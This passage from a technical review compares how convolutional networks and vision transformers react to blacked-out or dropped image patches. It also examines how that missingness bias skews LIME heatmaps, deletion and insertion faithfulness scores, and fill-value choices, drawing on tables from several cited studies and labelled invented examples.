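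ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, even though those patches are mostly background. ViT-S kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close the changed predictions were to the originals. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually close in meaning to the old one.

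The same contrast appeared between ViT-T and ResNet-18, and between ViT-S and two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and InceptionV3. Filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise instead of black made little difference. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Using very large patches also reduced it, perhaps because the resulting image looks less like a puzzle.

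Jain and colleagues also tested networks that list all the objects in a photograph. They blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. The ViT-S lists changed less than the ResNet-50 lists. Blacking out the person holding a dog would be a misleading way to measure how much the ResNet-50 relies on that person, because the blacking out itself also affects the network's output.

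### LIME on the two networks

LIME is especially vulnerable to this problem because it fits a linear model to the network's predictions on copies of an image with random patches missing. These experiments used 1,000 copies of each image. If ResNet-50 classifies many of them as crosswords and mazes, the linear model has little information about how each patch affects the original prediction.

Jain and colleagues first checked whether the heatmaps depend on the fill colour. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours, including black, white, red and yellow. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the sets of highest-scored patches, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The agreement was barely higher than between random heatmaps. For ViT-S the agreement was perfect, because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so all eight heatmaps were identical.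 This is convenient, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a fixed heatmap unrelated to the network would also agree with itself perfectly.

A removal test that compares four heatmaps per image is more informative. Three came from LIME, applied to the network being tested, a network of the same design trained from a different random start, and the other kind of network. The fourth consisted of random values. The researchers removed the patches each heatmap scored highest and counted how many predictions stayed the same. If the tested network's own heatmap is faithful, removing its top patches should change the prediction sooner than removing those from the other three.

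When patches were removed according to each of the four heatmaps, ResNet-50's predictions flipped at about the same rate for all of them. ViT-S's predictions flipped fastest with the network's own heatmap, followed by the heatmap from the other ViT-S. Few flipped with the ResNet-50 heatmap or the random one.

This comparison is fairer than comparing scores between networks, because it tests each network's own heatmap against random values on the same network. But the ResNet-50 result has two possible explanations. The test may be unable to distinguish a good heatmap from random values, because any set of black squares flips the prediction. Or the LIME heatmaps may be close to noise, because LIME computed them from the same kind of damaged pictures. The failure of ResNet-50's heatmaps on ViT-S fits the second explanation, but it would also occur if the two networks relied on different parts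 of the picture.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, concludes from these experiments that attribution methods may succeed to different degrees on different networks. That conclusion is reasonable for LIME but doesn't follow for Grad-CAM, which computes a heatmap without removing any of the image. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the experiments show only that a test with black squares may not distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one.

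### Dropping tokens or the network itself

The main experiments blacked out patches for ResNet-50 but discarded tokens for ViT-S, so either the network or the removal method could explain the results. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the comparison with the same problem, discarding tokens for the transformers but masking images for a ResNet-50.

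In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S on images with blacked-out pixels, rather than dropping its tokens. It still had much less missingness bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures: how widely predictions were spread over classes, how often they flipped, and how closely the new predictions were related to the original ones. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the trained network, and would remain in a study that blacked out pixels for both models.

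Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, had already found a large gap with black patches alone. Their procedure, PatchDrop, sets pixels to zero and, despite its name, drops no tokens. With half the patches black, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of ImageNet's test images correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, classified 70% correctly. With 90% of the patches black, the larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly.

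They also shrank whole pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black canvas of the usual size, which removed only fine detail. ResNet-50 classified about 5% correctly and DeiT-S about 63%. The smaller objects may explain some of ResNet-50's errors, but the experiment suggests that large black areas reduce accuracy even when they hide nothing.

These figures are harder to interpret because DeiT networks train on heavily augmented images, as Naseer and colleagues mention. Jain and colleagues still found a large gap when they trained both of their networks with the same simple augmentations, so heavy augmentation can't be the whole reason for the gap.

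### Newer convolutional networks

These comparisons usually use ResNet-50, a network from 2015, to represent all convolutional networks. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) object that earlier studies compared transformers with convolutional networks that had outdated designs and training. They instead used ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, and compared it with Swin transformers of nearly the same size and accuracy.

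The test images were computer-generated kitchen scenes in which a die, a bookend or an L-shaped block passed in front of an everyday object. ConvNeXt and Swin retained similar numbers of correct predictions until the object was mostly hidden, when Swin retained more.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of networks on images with random patches blacked out. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly, first with the pictures intact and then with half of each picture missing.

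| Network | Kind | Intact | Half missing, 16-pixel patches | Half missing, 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 97.2 | 70.1 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 97.8 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| ViT-T | global attention | 92.3 | 72.5 | 1.3 |
| ViT-S | global attention | 96.1 | 85.1 | 25.9 |
| ViT-B | global attention | 97.5 | 89.2 | 40.0 |
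| Swin-T | hierarchical | 97.2 | 91.1 | 85.4 |
| Swin-B | hierarchical | 97.6 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

When 16-pixel patches are removed, ConvNeXt-B loses only slightly more accuracy than ViT-B, a model of about the same size. ViT-S keeps a clear lead over ConvNeXt-T, but the gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, both convolutional, is far larger than any gap between ConvNeXt and the transformers. A result from ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks in general. Not every later convolutional network tolerates missing patches as well as ConvNeXt. Naseer and colleagues found that RegNetY, a convolutional network from 2020, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but much worse than even a small DeiT.

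The last column shows how much the shape of the removed regions matters. With 8-pixel patches, ViT-T falls to 1.3% and ConvNeXt-B does better than ViT-B. This is probably because each 16-pixel token covers four of the small patches, so blacking out half of them at random leaves only one token in sixteen undamaged. Swin starts from patches of 4 pixels, so many of its tokens remain whole. Naseer and colleagues found that ViTs were most tolerant when the black patches lined up with the network's grid, and that shifting the mask slightly hurt their largest model, ViT-L. They still found transformers ahead of ResNet-50 with shifted masks, and even when they blacked out single pixels. But studies that remove patches of exactly 16 by 16 pixels give ViTs an advantage.

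### The part played by training

Training can remove much of the bias without changing the architecture. Jain and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, and it kept its predictions far better than the first when patches were removed. They also trained a second ViT-S with half the tokens dropped, and it behaved much like the original.

The retrained ResNet-50 also passed the removal test that the original had failed. Removing patches according to its own LIME heatmap now flipped its predictions faster than using a heatmap from another ResNet-50, one from ViT-S or a random one. So a convolutional network can have LIME heatmaps that are clearly better than random. However, the retrained network is a different network, so its heatmaps may not explain the original.

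Ordinary training recipes can have a similar effect. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that alters some training images in ways that leave grey areas. When they greyed out patches, it lost far less accuracy than the standard version. Two networks named "ResNet-50" can therefore react very differently to the same test, and researchers should take this into account when they download networks for a study.

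Other experiments also indicate that tolerance is partly learned, but their results differ on how much depends on design. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that both ViT-S and ResNet-50 become much more tolerant after training on pictures with missing patches, and that ViT-S still loses accuracy more gradually. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) describes training in which patches from one picture replace patches in another. This made ConvNeXt more tolerant of hidden regions but didn't help the transformers, perhaps because they already had the ability it develops. Design probably contributes something, but no experiment here varies design alone across many networks, so it is hard to measure how much.

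### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi also built a rough equivalent of dropping tokens for convolutional networks, called layer masking. It requires no retraining. The network receives the image together with a mask that marks which pixels to keep, and both pass through every layer:

1. Before a convolution, the method fills a narrow strip inside each gap with averages of the neighbouring kept values, so that the filter meets no sharp edge.
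2. The filter runs as usual.
3. The mask shrinks or grows to match the new grid. An output cell counts as kept if its window contained at least one kept cell, and the method sets all other cells to zero.
4. At the end, where ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions, the method averages only over the kept ones.

The strip of averages is still a kind of fill value, but it comes from the surrounding image and changes from layer to layer. The table shows the effect on a standard ResNet-50. Each number is the area under the accuracy curve as 16-pixel patches are removed, so a higher number means the network is more tolerant of missing patches.

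| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When patches were replaced with black or grey, accuracy fell faster if they were removed in random order than if the most salient went first. A random heatmap would therefore have looked more faithful than one that correctly marked the important regions. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches tend to lie together, so removing them leaves one large hole, while randomly removed patches leave scattered squares that resemble a maze. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first reduced accuracy the most, as one would expect. DeiT networks still tolerated missing patches better than ResNet-50 with layer masking.

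Layer masking also improved the heatmaps. The researchers ran LIME on 512 images with each of the three removal methods, then replaced the 20 highest-scored patches with grey and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better heatmap. Accuracy was 70% for heatmaps made with black patches, 61% for grey and 33% for layer masking. The network and the final test were the same each time, so the difference must come from the heatmaps. Because the test also used grey, it favoured the heatmaps made with grey patches, but they still did much worse than those made with layer masking.

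This bears on both explanations for ResNet-50's failure in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. A removal test with grey patches can distinguish between LIME heatmaps on a ResNet-50, so the test is not always too insensitive, and heatmaps made with black patches seem to be poor. The comparison includes no random-heatmap control, so it doesn't show how poor they are, but it does show that LIME's faithfulness on a convolutional network depends heavily on how LIME removes patches. If LIME with black patches does worse on a ResNet-50 than on a transformer, the fault may be fixable without changing the network.

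The shape of a removed region can also reveal what was there. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out a pair of sunglasses exactly along its outline, ResNet-50 could still often recognise sunglasses from the shape. They measured the effect of the outline by cutting the mask into four pieces and moving the pieces to opposite corners, which keeps the mask's area but destroys its outline. The model relied least on the outline when they used layer masking. The ResNet-50 with the newer training recipe tolerated grey patches well but still used their shape for some classes, so training on damaged pictures solves only part of the problem.

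### Whether dropped tokens are unfamiliar input

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* overstates the case when it says that tokens can be discarded "entirely without causing missingness bias". A standard ViT trains only on complete sets of 196 patch tokens, so a set of 98 is unlike its training inputs. Dropping a token also raises the attention weights of all the others, which is why deleting the sky raised the score for "sailboat" in the earlier toy example.

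In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches from pictures and compared the class probabilities of ViT-Base networks with those for the full pictures. They used pictures from ten ImageNet classes, X-rays of bones and joints, and photographs of pets. To remove patches, they set the attention scores of the unwanted tokens to a large negative number before the softmax. This makes their attention weights practically zero, which is effectively the same as dropping the tokens.

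Removing patches can change a network's probabilities because the input is unfamiliar or because the picture contains less evidence. Covert and colleagues therefore also trained each network further on pictures with missing patches, teaching it to reproduce the original predictions for the full pictures. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods worked well even without this extra training. Beyond that, the predictions of networks without the extra training drifted away from the full-picture predictions, while those of networks with it stayed much closer. Both versions received the same remaining patches, so the difference reflects unfamiliar input.

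After the extra training, blacking out patches worked about as well as masking attention, so training with missing patches mattered more than how they were removed. This fits poorly with Jain and colleagues' conclusion that ViTs need no retraining. They tracked whether the top prediction flipped, whereas Covert and colleagues mainly tracked all the probabilities, which is a more sensitive measure. The different measures can't fully explain the disagreement, because accuracy showed a similar pattern. The datasets and network sizes also differed. For tests that remove most of the image, it is safer to assume that an ordinary ViT also needs some training with missing patches.

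Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found a similar result with medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, they trained a ViT-B/16 to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the model's predictions shifted towards "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Wong also worked on the 2022 experiments, in which black squares affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50.

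Bias here means how far the mix of predicted classes shifts when patches are removed, with zero meaning no shift. On one of the three medical image collections tested, the bias was 0.170 when the patches were blacked out. Dropping the tokens by masking attention lowered it only to 0.150, while filling the patches with the average colour lowered it to 0.097.

A small correction to the network's final scores worked far better, reducing the bias to 0.009. It multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, using values learned from pairs of intact and damaged pictures. Since the correction uses only the final scores, the network must still have extracted useful evidence from the damaged pictures, and much of the bias must lie in how the scores shift. This suggests a repair for removal tests that needs little computation and could work on either kind of network, but ViT-B/16 is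 the only image model on which Sridhar and colleagues tried it. They write that nobody yet knows how missingness bias varies with both the architecture and the variety of the images.

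## How removal tolerance changes deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion scores depend on the network as well as the heatmap. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 loses its prediction as soon as a few patches are blacked out. A network like this has a low probability curve whichever patches are removed first, which lowers both its deletion score, where lower is better, and its insertion score, where higher is better.

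### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a fragile network and a tolerant network classify the same picture of four equal patches, and both give the correct class a probability of 0.9. Their heatmaps are equally good because each ranks the patches perfectly for its own network. No other order would make that network's probability fall faster as patches are removed, or rise faster as they are restored.

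| Curve | 0 patches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, removing best first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Tolerant, removing best first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4125 |
| Fragile, adding best first | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2625 |
| Tolerant, adding best first | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The area lies under straight lines joining the points. Each step covers a quarter of the picture and the two end points count at half their value, so the first row gives 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.225.

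Neither network's heatmap is more faithful than the other's, but the fragile network does better on deletion, and the tolerant network's insertion score is more than twice as high. If convolutional networks are the fragile ones, a study that reports only deletion will tend to favour them, and a study that reports only insertion will tend to favour transformers.

### The same pattern in published scores

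In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran seven explanation methods on the convolutional network ResNet-101 and on two transformers, ViT-L and Swin-L. For each network, they used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly, and they set removed pixels to zero. Their own method, LiMA, splits the picture into 49 regions and orders them one at a time. Kernel SHAP estimates each region's average contribution over random subsets of visible regions, and HSIC is the black-box method from *Making Sense of Dependence*.

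| Method | Deletion: ResNet-101 | Deletion: ViT-L | Deletion: Swin-L | Insertion: ResNet-101 | Insertion: ViT-L | Insertion: Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.115 | 0.350 | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.354 | 0.418 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.307 | 0.148 | 0.240 | 0.420 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.194 | 0.416 | 0.430 | 0.288 | 0.494 | 0.479 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.195 | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.618 | 0.566 |
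| HSIC | 0.087 | 0.190 | 0.359 | 0.445 | 0.525 | 0.553 |
| LiMA, earlier version | 0.064 | 0.127 | 0.249 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.681 |
| LiMA | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.654 | 0.741 | 0.763 |

In every row, ResNet-101 has the lowest deletion score, and both transformers have higher insertion scores than ResNet-101. Taken alone, the deletion scores would suggest that convolutional heatmaps are more faithful, and the insertion scores would suggest the opposite. A difference in removal tolerance alone would produce this pattern. The heatmaps may also differ in quality, but we can't determine this by comparing the columns. The transformers are also several times larger than ResNet-101, and each network had its own set of pictures.

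Comparisons down a column are much more reliable, because the network, images and fill value stay the same. On ViT-L, LiMA's deletion score is about half that of RISE, so deleting in LiMA's order makes the probability fall faster. Chen and colleagues use their tables this way. Rankings can also be compared across columns. The seven methods have the same insertion ranking on ResNet-101 and ViT-L, and only the last two swap places on Swin-L.

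However, LiMA leads partly because it searches for regions that preserve the network's response when shown alone and destroy it when removed, which is close to what the insertion and deletion scores measure.

Even within a single column, the ranking of methods holds only for one score and one fill value. On ResNet-101, integrated gradients ranks first on deletion and last on insertion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that two related criteria from language research can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measures how far the prediction falls without the selected parts of the input, and the other measures how well it survives with only those parts. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a criterion must justify it by the explanation's purpose.

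### A random heatmap as the floor

A random-heatmap control is the average score from removing patches in many random orders, using the same pictures, network and fill value. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends this control together with a second reference, the best removal order that a brute-force search can find.

In the invented example, the random curves might look like this:

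| Network | Probability as random patches go | Random area | Heatmap's deletion score | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.9, 0.35, 0.12, 0.05, 0 | 0.2425 | 0.225 | 0.0175 |
| Tolerant | 0.9, 0.78, 0.55, 0.25, 0 | 0.5075 | 0.4125 | 0.095 |

Adding patches at random produces the same kinds of images as removing them at random, but in reverse order. With the same fill value, the random insertion scores are therefore also 0.2425 for the fragile network and 0.5075 for the tolerant one. Subtracting these leaves insertion gains of 0.02 and 0.0925. Measured as gains, the deletion and insertion results no longer contradict each other, and most of the tolerant network's insertion score of 0.60 is what random insertion would also give.

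The new verdict is also wrong. The two networks' heatmaps are equally good by construction, yet the tolerant network's deletion gain is more than five times the fragile network's. Any removal ruins the fragile network's prediction, so even a perfect heatmap can do only slightly better than chance. A small gain can therefore result from either a poor heatmap or an insensitive test.

A network's confidence also affects its gain. A third network whose probabilities were always two thirds of the tolerant network's, starting from 0.6, would have a gain of 0.063 instead of 0.095, even though its heatmap was just as good. Dividing each network's gain by its random area corrects for this, and both networks then get 0.19. The fragile network still gets only 0.07. Some researchers instead test only the pictures that a network classifies most confidently, but Hesse and colleagues object that those pictures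 may not be representative.

The gain also depends on how many parts of the input a network uses. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that add up contributions from four inputs. The contributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other, so both output 1. The exact explanation of each output is the list of contributions. Removing the inputs from largest to smallest contribution and averaging the drop from the original output over the four steps gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, where a higher score counts as more faithful.

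Removing inputs in random order gives an average drop of 0.625 for both models, so they have the same removal tolerance. Subtracting this drop from the scores of two perfect explanations, one for each model, leaves gains of 0.125 and 0.275. The second model's gain is larger because it relies mostly on one input. A network that uses evidence from across the image would likewise gain less than one that relies on a single spot.

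In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) ran the random control on four real networks: ResNet-50, VGG, AlexNet and ViT-B/16. Common removal tests often failed to distinguish established explanation methods from random pixel selection. Tests that deleted pixels did poorly on all four networks, and tests that replaced pixels with the average colour did poorly on the three convolutional ones.

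After the scores on each network were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between the real methods and the random control was 0.26 on ResNet-50 and 0.19 on ViT-B/16 when pixels were deleted. When pixels were replaced with the average colour, it was 0.22 and 0.54. Which network has the larger distance therefore depends on how pixels are removed. These distances can't rank the networks anyway, because the rescaling depends on which methods are tested, and the methods differed between the two kinds of network.

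### How much depends on the fill value

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) contains the most thorough test of fill values on both kinds of network. It used 11 fills to score 14,000 heatmaps from more than a dozen explanation methods on ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50. It also used nine fills to score 6,000 heatmaps on a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Some fills were a single colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour, and others were random noise. The rest shuffled the pixels, averaged the picture's colours or scrambled its spatial frequencies.

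The deletion ranking of the methods changed a lot with the fill on both networks, so a researcher could often find a fill that favoured a particular method. The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet50V2, but less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues attribute this difference to the transformer's design and the way its training images were altered.

A ranking that stays steady across fills turned out to be a poor sign of a metric's quality. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered picture was by comparing the network's internal response with its closest match among the training pictures. About 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar pictures, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. Insertion starts with only fill, so heatmaps score well when they quickly bring back something the network recognises. This holds under almost any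 fill, which may be why the ranking hardly changes. Insertion scores are therefore less useful for comparing networks, since they mostly reflect how each network handles pictures unlike those it trained on.

The problem exists even in a model with no hidden layers. For example, a model might compute the score $5a+2b$ from two pixels with brightness $a=0.2$ and $b=0.9$. Blacking out $a$ lowers the score by 1.0 and blacking out $b$ lowers it by 1.8, so a heatmap should rank $b$ first. But adding the same amount of noise to either pixel changes the score two and a half times as much at $a$, which would put $a$ first. Neither order is wrong, because blacking out a pixel measures how much its brightness contributes to the score, while adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that brightness.

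Picard and colleagues prove that for any such linear model, integrated gradients, RISE and two other methods get the best possible deletion score with a black fill. This fits the ResNet-101 result, where integrated gradients did best on deletion when removed pixels were set to zero. They also conclude that plain gradients are best for added noise, but this part of the proof has a mistake. The noise is never negative, so it raises the score at pixels with positive weights, and the order that lowers the score fastest is the reverse of the gradient's. The best order still depends on pixel brightness with a black fill but not with added noise.

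*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured the area under the random-removal curve while varying the fill, the number and shape of the regions, and the network (two differently trained ResNet-50s and a vision transformer). Changing the fill typically moved the area by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions and only 0.055 for the network. Three networks are a small sample, but a difference between architectures could easily be smaller than the effect of the fill value used to measure it.

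Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information without making the picture unfamiliar. None of the usual fills did both, and the ones that removed more information also made the pictures more unfamiliar. For most of the fills they tried, ResNet50V2 confidently predicted a class even when the whole picture was fill, so such pictures may not be blank to the network.

One proposal is to compute a separate fill image for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constants remain in the scores. It keeps the mix of fine and coarse detail typical of real photographs and changes only how that detail lines up. The resulting images looked very different across networks, which suggests that no single fill is neutral for all of them.

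The new fill removed more information than the usual fills that were equally unfamiliar to the network. A fill matched to each network also suits comparisons between architectures better than black squares. But removing more information doesn't show that scores based on the new fill rank heatmaps correctly, and the optimiser may not find the best image. Even with their own neutral fills, two networks could differ in how much evidence must remain for their predictions to hold.

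### Remedies and what they cost

The random control is the remedy that needs the least compute. With 20 removal steps, ten random orders add 200 network runs per picture for each network and fill value, and every heatmap on that network can reuse those runs. Every comparison between networks should include this control, since it shows how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves. However, it cannot put two networks on the same scale, as the worked example shows.

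Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which they call the symmetric relevance gain. When both scores use the same fill, the random floor cancels out, so one doesn't need to compute it. With this measure, method rankings stayed consistent across 40 ways of removing regions. Picard and colleagues tried it with ten fills and 12 methods on ResNet50V2, and the rankings still changed. They suspect the earlier test lacked fills that remove a lot of information. The measure also doesn't make networks comparable, since it gives 0.0375 for the fragile network and 0.1875 for the tolerant one.

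Edin and colleagues go further and rescale each score between the worst and best that any order could achieve for that network and input. In the worked example, both heatmaps would then correctly get a perfect 1. In their tests on text, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so the same raw score could be nearly perfect for the first and mediocre for the second. Rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful, but it rarely changed the ranking of methods within a model. Large differences between some models remained, so some networks may really be harder to explain.

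The rescaling takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is infeasible for more than a dozen or so regions, and the number of network runs in the faster search grows with the square of the number of regions. With the small search width that was enough for most of the paper's text datasets, its formula gives about 190,000 runs per picture for 196 patches, compared with 196 for the plain score. Using 49 regions would take about 12,000. The rescaling also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures, because the search may find an order that makes the network fail by producing odd-looking masks.

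Using several fill values shows whether a result depends on one of them, but it multiplies the work by the number of fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two for this reason. The precaution is worthwhile because the result can change with the fill, as in a test that Jia and colleagues ran on semiconductor wafer maps, where it reverses under blur. If the results differ between fills, however, the extra runs don't show which one to believe, and we may have to report no clear winner.

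Cohen and colleagues use an image generator to repaint the highest-scored patches as the network's second choice of class, then check whether the prediction changes to that class. This fill separated real heatmaps from random ones better than the usual fills did on the three convolutional networks, and about as well as blurring or the average colour on ViT-B/16. But generation is slow, and the generator could draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes well enough for ResNet-50 to recognise them, and 704 for ViT-B/16. Picard and colleagues also object that such fills can put back the evidence they were meant to remove, for example by replacing snow with more snow when a network recognises a husky by the snow around it.

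Rank correlation with single deletions avoids the area under the curve. The evaluator removes each patch by itself, records how far the class score falls, and checks whether the heatmap ranks the patches in the same order. Suppose removing each of the four patches alone lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50 for the fragile network, and by 0.20, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.05 for the tolerant one. Both heatmaps rank the patches in that order, so both get a correlation of 1.

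Hesse and colleagues recommend this kind of score for comparing networks because a change in confidence that preserves the order of the drops can't improve it. Computing it also leaves most of the picture intact. However, the score can't measure a heatmap's detail within a patch or detect the combined effect of several patches. If two patches contain the same evidence, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would destroy the prediction. As with SaCo, the order can be accidental when the drops are nearly equal, as they are for the fragile network here.

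Retraining a network on pictures with missing patches directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar input. Hesse and colleagues remove one random patch from half of the training pictures, which matches the single deletions in their test. Retraining a ResNet-50 this way took about seven hours on their hardware, and every other network in a comparison needs its own retraining. Because the missing patches are random, their position gives no clue to the class, and one retrained network can be used to test all explanation methods. The older ROAR procedure retrains the network for every method after each stage of removal, so it tests each method on different networks.

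This retraining wouldn't make a full deletion curve reliable, because the curve soon reaches pictures with far more than one patch missing. The networks would need to be retrained on pictures with many patches missing. Even then, two networks may tolerate missing patches to different degrees, so the random control is still necessary. A retrained network's heatmaps also may not explain the original network.

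## Whether the two kinds of network combine evidence differently

Some networks may be harder to explain because their predictions depend on combinations of regions. A network might need both the hull and the sails to predict "sailboat", or either one might be enough. It might also add up weak evidence from across the image.

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) examines 13 networks for differences in how convolutional networks and transformers combine evidence.

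### Small sets of patches that are enough

They divided each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, kept some patches visible and replaced the rest with a blurred copy. A set of patches $N$ is minimally sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of the class probability $f_c$ that the full image $I$ gets, and no smaller part of it does:

$$f_c(N)\ge 0.9\,f_c(I),\qquad f_c(n)<0.9\,f_c(I)\ \text{ for every } n\subset N.$$

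49 patches form too many sets to try them all, so the researchers used a beam search, which follows only the five most promising candidates at each step and can miss some sets. The technique comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which reports an average of two sufficient sets per picture when the sets share no patches, and five when they may share one.

Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each minimal set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that kept, for example, half of the original probability. They call a network compositional if it has many such subsets, because each patch adds some evidence and losing one only lowers the confidence. In a disjunctive network, any one of several small sets is enough for a confident prediction, but confidence drops quickly when a set is incomplete.

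Two invented networks illustrate the difference on a picture of ten patches. The first gives the class a probability of 0.15 for each visible patch, up to a maximum of 0.9. Any six patches therefore form a minimal set. There are 210 such sets, and each has 41 smaller subsets that keep at least half the probability. The second network gives 0.9 if both patches in any of three particular pairs are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Its only minimal sets are those three pairs, and none has a smaller subset that keeps at least half the probability.

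### The 13 networks

The table gives averages over 5,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50-C1, C2 and D are versions of ResNet-50 trained with newer recipes. The distilled transformers were trained partly to match the predictions of a convolutional network.

| Network | Kind | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Subsets keeping 80% | Subsets keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
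| ResNet-50 | older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C1 | newer training | 9.5 | 6.4 | 194 | 592 |
| ResNet-50-C2 | newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ResNet-50-D | newer training | 9.9 | 6.0 | 147 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T | newer convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T | transformer | 7.2 | 8.8 | 432 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
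| PiT-S | transformer | 7.9 | 7.5 | 131 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S | distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |
| PiT-S | distilled | 10.1 | 5.9 | 49 | 334 |
| LeViT-256 | distilled | 12.6 | 5.5 | 55 | 254 |

At the 50% threshold, the four ordinary transformers have thousands of subsets, while VGG19 and the ResNets have hundreds. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, resembles the transformers, and the distilled transformers resemble the ResNets. Distillation reduced DeiT-S from 2,408 subsets to 468, so training can change this behaviour even when the design stays almost the same.

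Jiang and colleagues call traditional convolutional networks disjunctive, but that description fits the newer ResNets better than the older networks. VGG19 and the original ResNet-50 have the fewest minimal sets of all 13 networks, and their sets are nearly as large as those of PiT-S. These two networks differ from the transformers mainly in how fast their confidence falls when a set loses patches, which could simply reflect a low tolerance for removal.

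The averages also don't show how much the results vary. At the 80% threshold, DeiT-S has fewer subsets than any of the three newer ResNets. Nine sets of eight patches have only about 2,300 smaller subsets in total, so Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come largely from pictures with far larger sets, unless the count includes some subsets more than once. But set size can't fully explain the counts, since ConvNeXt has smaller sets than ResNet-50 but 18 times as many subsets. Jiang and colleagues warn that these are trends across a dataset, and that on many pictures all the networks rely on similar features.

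### The effect of normalization

ConvNeXt has no attention, so something else must explain its high count. Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters and Swin-T with smaller attention windows, then changed the normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network to keep training stable.

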